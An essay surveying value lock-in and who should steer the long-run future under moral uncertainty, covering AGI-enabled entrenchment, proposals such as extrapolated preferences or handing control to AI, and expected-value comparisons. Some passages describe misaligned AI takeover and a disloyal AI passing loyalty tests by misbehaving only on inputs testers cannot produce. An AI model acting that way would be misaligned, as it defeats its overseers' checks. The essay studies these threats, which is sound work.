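# Value lock-in and who should control the long-run future under moral uncertainty

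## The question and the terms it uses

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that guide civilisation are very likely to stay fixed for a very long time. Philosophers and AI theorists began to discuss the possibility seriously in the early 2000s, because advanced artificial intelligence might let whoever holds power keep their values in force long after any human ruler would have died. If one set of values could shape the reachable universe for millions of years, whose values should they be? Should anyone fix a set of values at all when nobody can show which moral view is correct?

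No society has yet faced the choice in this form, though some have kept a moral outlook in place for a very long time. Confucianism began as one of many rival schools in China before the country's unification in 221 BC. The Han emperors adopted it as official doctrine in the second century BC. It lost influence after their dynasty fell but later recovered. For most of the period from the seventh century to the twentieth, the state recruited officials through examinations that came to centre on its classics. The Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905, the monarchy fell in 1912, and within a few years prominent writers were blaming Confucian teaching for China's weakness. Lock-in in the full sense would require a way to stop successors from thinking differently and to keep foreign powers out, and the doctrine's guardians had never been able to do either.

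### Lock-in, control and drift

Some definitions of lock-in are stricter than others. *Value lock-in* (2022), an online reference entry, reserves the term for values that "can no longer be altered". *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a good reason to reject that standard. A ruler may be able to change course but never do so, and such rulers are among the main cases people have in mind when they worry about lock-in.

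The essay's preferred definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman published in October 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) By this definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if, before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but after it, they all hold values from a much smaller set. It must also be very unlikely that any of them will then adopt values from outside that set.

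This makes lock-in a matter of degree, since the definition doesn't specify how much smaller the set must be. A locked-in civilisation could also keep changing within narrow limits. A controller might even commit to a method, such as revising its values whenever it meets a better argument, and keep to that method for a million years while its values change. Several proposals for the long-run future would fix a method in this way, so it is useful to ask exactly what each would hold constant.

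The controller is the person, group, AI system or institution whose values steer the use of most resources. A transfer of control is any change of controller, whether chosen, seized or gradual. A takeover is a transfer in which someone seizes control without the consent of those who held it, such as a coup by generals or a successful revolt by misaligned AI. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Transfers and lock-in can occur separately. Elections regularly change the controller without locking in any values, and a government that already holds power could entrench its values without a transfer.

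A handoff is a deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, uses the word more widely. It also counts a slow shift in which AI systems make more and more of the important decisions because they are better at making them, much as each generation takes over from the last without a vote. That shift does transfer control, but the wider usage blurs the important difference between relying on AI systems that people have examined and relying on ones they haven't. Adelstein replies that even a gradual shift would contain discrete decisions, such as giving AI systems control over the legal system, and that people could apply their tests at those points.

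Value drift is change in a controller's values over time that does not come from better reasoning. For example, a police force has drifted if it grows harsher because harsh officers win promotion. Abandoning a practice after studying its effects would be learning instead. Outsiders can find it hard to tell drift from learning, and a drifting controller will usually describe the change as learning.

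### Three kinds of uncertainty

Anyone who has to choose a controller is ignorant of several things at once, and they call for different remedies.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, and it would remain even if we knew every fact about the controller and the world. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people should exist and how well off they should be, shows how much the choice of view can matter. Totalists hold that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. Critical-level theorists hold that an extra happy life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose the most efficient way to maximise total welfare is to create enormous numbers of lives that are only slightly good. Then, Bentham's Bulldog suggests, the critical-level theorist's ideal world might have something like 1%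 of the value that a totalist thinks possible, while the totalist's ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the two views do conflict in this way, and philosophers who have spent careers on the question still disagree.

A second uncertainty is factual and concerns what a controller, whether a mind or an institution, values now. Someone could be certain that totalism is true and still not know whether a politician or AI system accepts it. Bentham's Bulldog would accept either of two sorts of evidence that an AI system has no hidden motives. One is consistently good behaviour in important situations where the system could have misbehaved, and the other is research that identifies its motives from its internal workings. For human rulers, the evidence is mostly what they have said and done, often while they had less power than they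 would have as controllers.

Another question is what the controller will come to value. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a book review, that immortality does not make values stable. He is responding to people who worry about lock-in, who often argue that AI systems could be immortal because software can be copied onto new machines. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that old software rots. He is right that long life alone does not imply fixed values, but whether technology could keep values fixed is a separate question.

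Uncertainty about the future, about morality, and about an AI system's actual values interact. A controller that freezes today's values removes most of the uncertainty about the future but makes any moral mistake in those values permanent. An AI system that revises its values through argument has some chance of correcting the mistake, but its later values are harder to predict. A proposal that looks excellent if a system has the values its makers describe may look terrible once we assign a realistic probability to that assumption.

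### What "the right values" means

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct moral view to be uncertain about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and anti-realism is the view that none are. This definition of realism is close to the one the philosopher William MacAskill gives in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse. Some philosophers would also call a theory realist if it made moral truth depend on people's attitudes.

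For a moral realist, the right values are the ones that match the moral truth. Everyone alive could agree on a set of values and be mistaken, so a universally popular lock-in could still be a disaster that nobody notices. The controller's identity matters mainly as evidence of how likely they are to find the truth and act on it. Finding it isn't enough, because a controller could know what is good and not care.

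An anti-realist has no such independent standard. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. People can be wrong about where reflection would lead them, so an anti-realist can still be uncertain about values and regret a hasty lock-in. But these are one person's preferences. If two people reflected ideally and still disagreed, nothing further would show that one of them was right, and "whose values?" would have no neutral answer. The anti-realist would need to add something, perhaps a principle of fairness or a bargain, or admit to favouring their own side.

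As a compromise, Bentham's Bulldog adds that if there are no moral facts, the AI systems in charge should act as though a parliament of moral theories were voting, with seats allotted according to the views humans would hold after ideal reflection. If 50% would become totalists, 30% would adopt a person-affecting view (roughly, that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, rather than how many happy people there are) and 20% would become critical-level theorists, the seats would be divided in those proportions. This scheme is reasonable, but it does not follow from anti-realism, because counting humans equally and counting only humans are moral choices. An anti-realist who gave seats to animals or AI systems would get a different parliament.

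A realist has some reason to expect careful reasoners who start far apart to end up close together, as they tend to in mathematics, while an anti-realist would need evidence about psychology to expect the same. MacAskill accepts that a reader's metaethics may affect how likely they think convergence is, but he denies that anti-realism makes the whole inquiry irrelevant.

The difference matters in practice because somebody may have to write the instructions for AI systems. In a Forethought podcast interview, Adelstein considered whether to tell them to do what is objectively good or what humans would want on reflection. He leans towards telling them to do what is objectively good, and expects the two to converge in the end. If anti-realism is true, however, "what is objectively good" refers to nothing. His essay therefore recommends telling AI systems to follow the true moral theory if there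 is one, and otherwise some reasonable compromise.

### The options

The literature contains seven broad answers to the question of whose values should steer the long-run future.

- Fix present values. A controller writes down the moral convictions of its own time and has AI systems enforce them. MacAskill thinks that committing today to any particular vision would be a great mistake, since people have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like.
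- Fix extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer and better. The best-known version comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, who proposed that an AI act on the extrapolated preferences of humanity where these agree. The proposal is usually known as CEV.
- Leave control to AI systems whose values nobody chose. This could follow a takeover by misaligned AI, or a slower process in which profit-seeking systems acquire most of the world's resources. Neither need leave the universe empty. As Forethought points out, AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so calling the outcome bad requires a judgement about how good that civilisation would be.
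- Hand control to AI systems that people have chosen for their moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog defends this option, on condition that the systems first show themselves to be aligned, coherent and well tested.
- Give control to one person or a small group, or fail to stop them from taking it.
- Divide control among many parties. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend a form of this, with markets and democratic government extended to AI systems and space settlements. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, imagine a loose hierarchy of federated governments in which some planets largely run themselves.
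- Postpone the permanent decision. Waiting has option value, which is the extra expected value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* treats timing as something people can influence, for example through international agreements that slow the development of AGI.

The options overlap. A dictator could order an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated preferences, and an electorate could vote for a handoff. Postponing the decision also requires someone in control, to keep the peace and stop others from deciding early. Some binding commitments could still be made before the final one. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes a case for allowing some early agreements while none of the parties knows who will come out ahead, with limits on how much of the future anyone could stake. The terms would then reflect mutual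 benefit more than bargaining power.

### How the debate developed

The modern discussion grew out of work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), dealt with what such a system should aim at, though he did not think this was the most urgent problem. He listed three tasks and ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" in the middle for theoretical difficulty. He called designing a goal that would not accidentally wipe out the human species "the hard part". He compared arguing about the content of the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution. He also described CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting process that could rewrite or replace itself, so even this early proposal was not a plan to freeze a list of values.

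The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, as would a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that its followers enforced on everyone. A singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonise space. The drawback is that everything depends on a single order, with no neighbours to correct its failures by drawing away its people, providing inventions to copy or invading. Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then remain stable forever.

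MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the subject to a general readership. It compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), one of a series of critical posts on the blog Crooked Timber, says this argument rests on three contentious claims: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to show early plasticity followed by rigidity. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill prefers to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if lock-in is coming anyway, he prefers open-minded and exploratory values to parochial ones. Hanson's review objected that the book conflates two processes: the conquest of the world by a power with stable values, and long competition that leaves the fittest values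 in the majority without any conquest. The distinction matters because measures against a conqueror may do nothing about competition.

Forethought's work since 2025 has shifted the emphasis from avoiding catastrophe to improving the futures in which humanity survives. To illustrate why, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the expected value of the future if it survives is 10% of the best feasible. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. These inputs are close to his own views, but the result is sensitive to them. If the expected value of surviving futures were 50% of the best, the ratio would fall to 4. He also concedes that improving good futures is probably less tractable than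 preventing disasters. For the near term, he prefers to aim for "viatopia", a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This estimate is a personal judgement, but if it is roughly right, people alive today will see a substantial part of the question settled.

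Goldstein and Salib think that this literature starts in the wrong place. They separate the question of which outcomes are best, on which reasonable people disagree, from the question of which institutions tend to find better outcomes, and they would put most of the effort into the second. A society with working markets and elections can keep correcting itself without anyone deciding in advance whose values should win. This argument has considerable merit, but choosing institutions still requires moral judgments. Goldstein and Salib themselves warn that AI voters, because they are easy to copy, could break a democracy that admitted them carelessly. Someone has to decide which beings get a vote and how many copies of each may vote, and if AI systems vastly outnumber humans, that decision would largely determine who the controller is.

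## How values could be made permanent

The choice of controller matters for millions of years only if a controller could keep its values in force that long, and no ruler has come close. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that AGI would change this. It claims that AGI would let people preserve very detailed statements of values without losing any information. With enough investment, people could then build AI-run institutions that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them or until stopping is what the values call for. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, if the holders of most of the world's wealth and military strength backed its creation and its founders equipped it to defend itself.

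These are claims about feasibility, and the paper discusses only briefly whether anyone would want to do this. The argument requires AGI that is at least as cheap as human labour, but not superintelligence. According to the paper, lock-in would not necessarily be possible as soon as such systems exist, because AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop.

### Storing a goal

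A written constitution preserves values poorly because copies decay and the text gives no guidance on events its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would handle such events by storing minds as well as text. If engineers could run detailed copies of human brains on computers, an institution could put new questions to copies of its founders long after their deaths. Otherwise, it could store an AI system designed to interpret the founders' rules. The institution's goal might be to make all major decisions democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons, honour a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

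Decay is easier to deal with, because computers can store several copies of the same data and use them to correct errors. In the online discussion of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden started with an error rate for ordinary computer memory, p, of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. If a computer stores N copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day, a bit is lost only if most of its copies flip on the same day. The chance of this happening on a given day is about 3p² with three copies and about 10p³ with five.

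| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Any given bit is almost certainly safe, but a petabyte contains a million or more errors |
| 5 | The whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of being intact |

An earthquake could still destroy a whole machine, so Finnveden proposes keeping five copies at each of five sites, 25 in all. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, and staff replace a lost copy within a day, there is about a 99.96% chance that the five sites will never all fail together in a billion years. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

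The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a working civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. It therefore doesn't cover an attack or design flaw that affects every copy at once. Within those limits it is convincing, and the claim about storage is probably the best-supported step in the argument.

### Applying an old goal to a new world

Even a perfectly stored goal can be unclear in a new situation. The institution would then start a fresh copy of the stored judge, brief it on the facts and ask for a ruling. The copy would have had no earlier experiences that could have changed its values. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

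The briefing is the weak point, because a judge from the distant past might have to learn a great deal to understand the case, and that learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some warning signs. The informed judge's wishes might plainly contradict its original values. A less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the reasoning, might be confident that the judge had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Or the ruling might depend on something the judges consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments. The institution could look for these signs by briefing many copies in different ways, having them debate, and letting the less informed copies question the others.

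Most of the institution's AI systems would do ordinary work and would have to learn, but the institution could reset them often to a state it had already tested. For jobs that require long experience, such as engineering research, copies that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each new design. Several similar systems could also do the same task independently and take a majority vote, which would remove random drift.

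Supervisors would test an AI system's loyalty in simulated crises. A disloyal system could pass every test if it misbehaved only after seeing an input the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The proposed remedy is to supervise the system closely whenever such an input appears and to inspect its internal computations for signs of its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote the necessary resources could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection.

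All of this assumes that people can align AGI. The authors argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The AI systems need not be smarter than humans, and a dominant institution could use slow and wasteful methods because it could ban unaligned competitors. Its founders might also accept an AI system that only mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to trust an endless succession of human heirs. If nobody solves even this version, the authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, which would be unlikely to restore the instability of ordinary politics.

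Some arguments might still unsettle every judge that heard them. The institution could then choose a safe, second-best option and keep its systems away from the argument in future. It could even halt philosophy altogether, or all technological and social change. That last resort makes the feasibility claim hard to refute, because a stagnant civilisation has little left to learn. But it also means that the best-supported kind of lock-in is one that few thoughtful people would want. If the AI systems have interests of their own, constantly resetting and testing them might also be a serious wrong, though unscrupulous founders might not care.

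### Revolt, disaster and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues next imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems do every essential job, including food production, administration and military command. A general strike would therefore achieve nothing, and opponents could harm the institution only by taking dangerous action. Since AI systems would probably far outnumber humans, the institution could assign one to watch each person all the time.

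The cost of this surveillance depends heavily on progress in computing. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average output per person. The paper reports that computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. One decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000. The paper also predicts that AGI will make the world much richer.

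They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The institution could even let the population change its policies by voting, since preventing revolution doesn't require ignoring elections. Their main worry about this step is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

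Natural disasters are a smaller threat. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, but at a constant rate that adds up to a 63% chance over a million years. A very long-lived institution would therefore have to be much hardier than humanity is now. This is probably possible, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by filling the sky with dust, which blocks the sun and makes crops fail. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy, and biological pandemics wouldn't affect them.

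The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution that wanted to last longer would have to settle other star systems. Distant colonies could not consult one another quickly, but each could carry the same stored values and the same procedure for settling disagreements when they met. Alien civilisations are harder to plan for, since they might be stronger at first contact. According to the models the paper treats as best, first contact is probably billions of years away.

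They are most confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. They are less sure about alignment and drift than about storage and defence. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

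### Permanence without a founding plan

A dominant institution of this kind would need founders who set out to build it. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, describes several routes to permanence that require much less planning.

Values could become permanent if rulers stopped dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People could also design new beings to hold their values. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A regime could then do without secret police, because its subjects would sincerely support it. Even a free society might unintentionally make its morality permanent. If moral progress depends on young people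 forming their own views, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it could end that progress.

People might also edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, or adopt a preference, such as wanting to obey a teacher, along with a desire to keep it. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond zealots if communities expected members to prove their commitment this way.

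Other developments would remove sources of change that used to upset settled arrangements. If one power dominated the world, it would have no foreign competitors. If scientists had discovered every major technology, no new invention could overturn the existing order. And if space settlements are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first claims a star system could hold it indefinitely. Groups might claim star systems as they reached them, or governments might auction them to whoever was richest at the time. Either way, the initial allocation would strongly affect the final one, even if owners later traded. Competition for star systems could begin early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

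Rulers could secure all this in stages. For example, a world government might entrench itself for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period of security lets the government secure a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues had similarly argued that an institution could build up its stability in stages, improving the technology as it went and deciding only gradually what to preserve.

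The process can continue indefinitely only if the risk of failure at each stage keeps falling fast enough. If each stage lasted twice as long as the one before and carried a 10% risk of losing power, the government would have about a 12% chance of surviving 20 stages, or more than ten million years, but it would eventually fall. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

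MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last this long. The closest he comes to a single number is his estimate that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century, which he doesn't divide among the mechanisms. For rough timing, he cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that, when he wrote in August 2025, gave AGI a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive technological and industrial growth, which would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. To show that people would have a motive for lock-in, he points to the long history of rulers who purged their opponents, from Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror. This history is convincing evidence that some people would try to make their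 power permanent, but weaker evidence that they would succeed, since all the regimes he lists from before this century lost power or changed greatly.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), gives a reason to expect lock-in eventually even if most societies reject it. A society that avoids lock-in has to keep avoiding it, whereas a few years under a government that favours lock-in might be enough to make it last indefinitely. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, a society would have a 37% chance of avoiding lock-in for 1,000 years and almost no chance of avoiding it for 10,000. The argument fails if the yearly risk falls towards zero, but a society could probably achieve that only by making some safeguards very stable, which would itself be a limited form of lock-in.

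### What exactly would last

The word "permanent" can apply to a goal, an institution or a distribution of power, and any of these can outlast the others.

A goal can survive the institution that first adopted it. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have an extremely lasting influence if the United States leads in developing superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then adopt recognisably liberal ideas. The republic itself could disappear in the process. Widely separated space colonies could also pursue the same stored goal under governments with nothing else in common.

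An institution can also last while its goals change. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change, so its procedures could outlive any particular policy. They think building such an institution might be good.

A distribution of power can persist even when goals and institutions change. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, its owners could convert to a new religion or replace their government without changing how much anyone else controls. The initial division would still matter a great deal, because it would determine how many resources each group could devote to the goals it later adopted. Because this kind of permanence doesn't require a world dictator, measures to prevent one would do little about it.

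### Whether minds and groups can stay the same

The main doubt about whether lock-in is feasible concerns how minds store values. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, an institution could protect the file and leave the rest of the system free to learn. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences can shift them. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would have separable values either. Finnveden and colleagues accept that he may be right and designed the resets and supervision for that case. An institution needs only to notice when its members change and replace them, which is less demanding than building minds that never change.

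That reply works less well if every copy shares the same weakness. In the discussion with Finnveden and colleagues, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined a civilisation committed to maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly excellent argument that a new method would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument seems sound only because of a flaw in the reasoning of all the civilisation's AI systems, and the method produces something other than pleasure. Majority votes wouldn't help, because every voter would make the same mistake. Finnveden replied that a civilisation could re-examine the argument under many different conditions, and that open-minded people with unlimited time would probably not stay wrong for ever. A civilisation that feared such arguments could instead forbid nearly all its AI systems from doing anything resembling philosophy,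 though he thought this a bad idea.

Dai then questioned whether feasibility was the right question. If the only workable method of lock-in wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether the method worked. He also doubted that a civilisation could stop philosophy and keep its technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Both points are sound, and they suggest that goals which need little interpretation, such as a ban on a weapon or obedience to a fixed scripture, would be much easier to lock in than a commitment to do whatever is best. Worryingly, a controller with crude values would then find it easier to make them permanent than a careful thinker would.

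The values of a whole society might also drift far from their starting point, even if every AI system did as it was told, because no civilisation has ever had much central control over its culture and large organisations tend to decay. Finnveden and colleagues answer that past instability had specific causes, including invasion, the deaths of leaders and new technologies, and that AGI could remove each of them. The evidence on death is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, most rulers would also need subordinates who never turned against them, so the argument depends much more on loyal AI systems than on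 long life.

### Whether one power has to win

Hanson also objects that immortal beings could keep competing with one another forever, as bacteria do. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario in which a single power could impose stable values everywhere. In that scenario, called "foom", one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. Hanson considers this unlikely, and adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

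The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on foom (one AI rapidly improving itself and overtaking all others), because a majority of the existing powers could agree to set up a dominant institution. A lock-in that lasted a billion years would also cover nearly everything at stake in the choice of a controller. Hanson himself fears that central powers strong enough to regulate competition between cultures would make values converge much faster. That fear is hard to reconcile with strong doubts that lock-in is feasible, though it fits his view that regulators are a greater danger than runaway machines.

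Karnofsky also thinks technology is less likely to end competition than any other source of change, but he describes several ways military competition could end. The first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of centuries of scientific progress within months. The major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or settlements might prove too hard to attack. Continued competition could also have a predictable result, with the most ambitious and aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy. He calls his treatment of lock-in underdeveloped and says that most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it.

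In a comment on *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden agreed that rivalry among many powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He gave a non-trivial probability to a dominant institution emerging, and also to rivals agreeing on a stable compromise or settling into a balance that favours defence. He admitted that he believed this largely because these outcomes sound plausible and he had heard no strong argument for any particular alternative.

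## Calculating the value of a transfer of control under moral uncertainty

If lock-in is feasible, somebody may have to choose a controller before anyone knows which moral view is correct. One way to compare the candidates is to ask how good a future each would produce if a given moral view were correct, and then average the answers, with more weight on the more plausible views. For a controller i, this gives the expected value

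EV(i) = Σ c(m) · [q(i,m) · 1 + (1 − q(i,m)) · r(i,m)]

The sum covers every moral view m that the chooser takes seriously. The chooser's credence in a view, c(m), is how probable they think it is, and their credences add up to 1. q(i,m) is the chance that controller i would reach the best achievable future if m is correct, and r(i,m) is the average value of what it would produce if it fell short. Each view has its own scale, with extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1, so r is negative if the controller's failures would be worse than extinction on average. The value of a transfer of control is the new controller's expected value minus the old one's.

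The condition "if m is correct" matters because a controller's behaviour can depend on which moral view is correct. Suppose the best future for a totalist and the best future for a critical-level theorist can't both happen. A controller with fixed goals behaves the same way whichever view is correct, so its two values of q can't add up to more than 1. A controller that investigates ethics and acts on what it finds can exceed this limit. It could have a 70% chance of finding and following totalism if totalism is true, and the same chance of finding and following the critical-level view if that view is true.

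### A comparison of two controllers

Suppose control could go either to an AI system that permanently carries out humanity's extrapolated preferences or to AI systems that reason about ethics for themselves. Suppose also that there are only two moral views to consider, a fussy one on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, and an easygoing one on which a wide range does. The numbers are illustrative and reflect a guess that the ethical reasoners would be more likely to find the best future, but that their failures would suit people less well.

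| Controller | q on both views | r, fussy view | r, easygoing view | Expected value, fussy view | Expected value, easygoing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed extrapolated preferences | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.208 | 0.92 |
| AI handoff | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.70 |

Fixed preferences, for example, are worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 on the fussy view. A handoff is better by 0.198 on that view and worse by 0.22 on the easygoing view, so it has the higher expected value if credence in the fussy view is above 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.198), or about 0.53.

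Raising a candidate's q by some amount raises its value by that amount times (1 − r). On the fussy view, failures are worth almost nothing, so the chance of reaching the best future is nearly all that matters. On the easygoing view, an extra ten percentage points of q would add only 0.01 to the value of fixed preferences, because their failures are already worth 0.9. Someone with the fussy view and someone with the easygoing view could therefore disagree about which facts are worth investigating, even if they agreed on every fact about the candidates.

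The calculation so far gives the gap between extinction and the best future equal weight on both views. If the gap counts ten times as much on the fussy view, the handoff's advantage there becomes 1.98, and the threshold falls to 0.22 ÷ 2.20, or 0.10. Someone 90% confident in the easygoing view would then be indifferent between the two controllers.

If the stakes are equal again but a handoff carries a 5% chance of an outcome worth −5, such as a universe with a great deal of suffering, its value on the fussy view falls to 0.95 × 0.406 − 0.05 × 5, or about 0.14. On the easygoing view, it falls to about 0.42. The handoff is now the worse option on both views, so no change in credences or relative stakes could make it the better one. Even for someone certain of the fussy view, a 3.7% chance of this disaster would cancel the handoff's advantage. If the bad outcome were worth −1 instead, a 5%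 chance would only raise the threshold to about 0.70.

This variation favors fixed preferences by assuming that they carry no risk of disaster. If both options had the same 5% risk, the threshold would go back to 0.53.

### How many moral views are fussy

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that most plausible moral views are fussy. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and measures the value of other futures with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.3 on a given view if, on that view, it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. A view is fussy to the extent that mostly great futures would be unlikely (below 1%, say) if humanity survived but nobody tried harder than people do now to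 achieve the best outcome.

A world can score low on this scale without being miserable. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth with a restored natural environment and very little animal suffering. A totalist would agree that this is wonderful but still give it a score near zero, because it leaves almost all of the reachable universe unused.

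Even a much larger civilisation could lose most of its potential value through one mistake that nobody living in it resented. It might own digital minds that were entitled to much better lives. It might fill space with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be excellent if only experience matters but would waste nearly all of the potential value if other things matter too.

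To show how a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, MacAskill and Moorhouse model that value as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. With five random factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than 75% of the others is worth 0.034. About 0.6% of futures are at least half as valuable as a future at the 99.99th percentile, so a view with this structure would be fussy.

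The independence assumption matters when choosing a controller. Someone who reasons well about the treatment of digital minds will probably also reason well about welfare and population size, so a controller that scores well on one factor is likely to score well on the others. A controller that scored 0.9 on all five factors would produce a future worth 0.59. With twenty factors, scoring 0.9 on each would produce a future worth only 0.12. The model explains well why the best future might be a small target, but nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they multiply.

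The second half of the essay classifies views by how value grows with resources. It sets aside views on which some outcomes can't be compared at all.

| Kind of view | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, with value proportional to resources | Fussy | Most of the reachable universe must go to nearly the best possible use |
| Bounded, with a limit on the value of the whole universe | Fussy | Humanity's contribution is too small for the limit to matter |
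| Bounded, with a low limit on humanity's contribution, adding up goods and bads separately | Fussy | A tiny share of bad things spoils the result |
| Bounded, with a low limit on humanity's contribution, subtracting bads from goods first | Easygoing | A large surplus of goods gets close to the limit despite many bads |

On the unbounded views, filling the Milky Way with an ideal society would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Filling all of them with merely pleasant lives could still fall far short, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best use of matter and energy to produce far more value than almost any other use.

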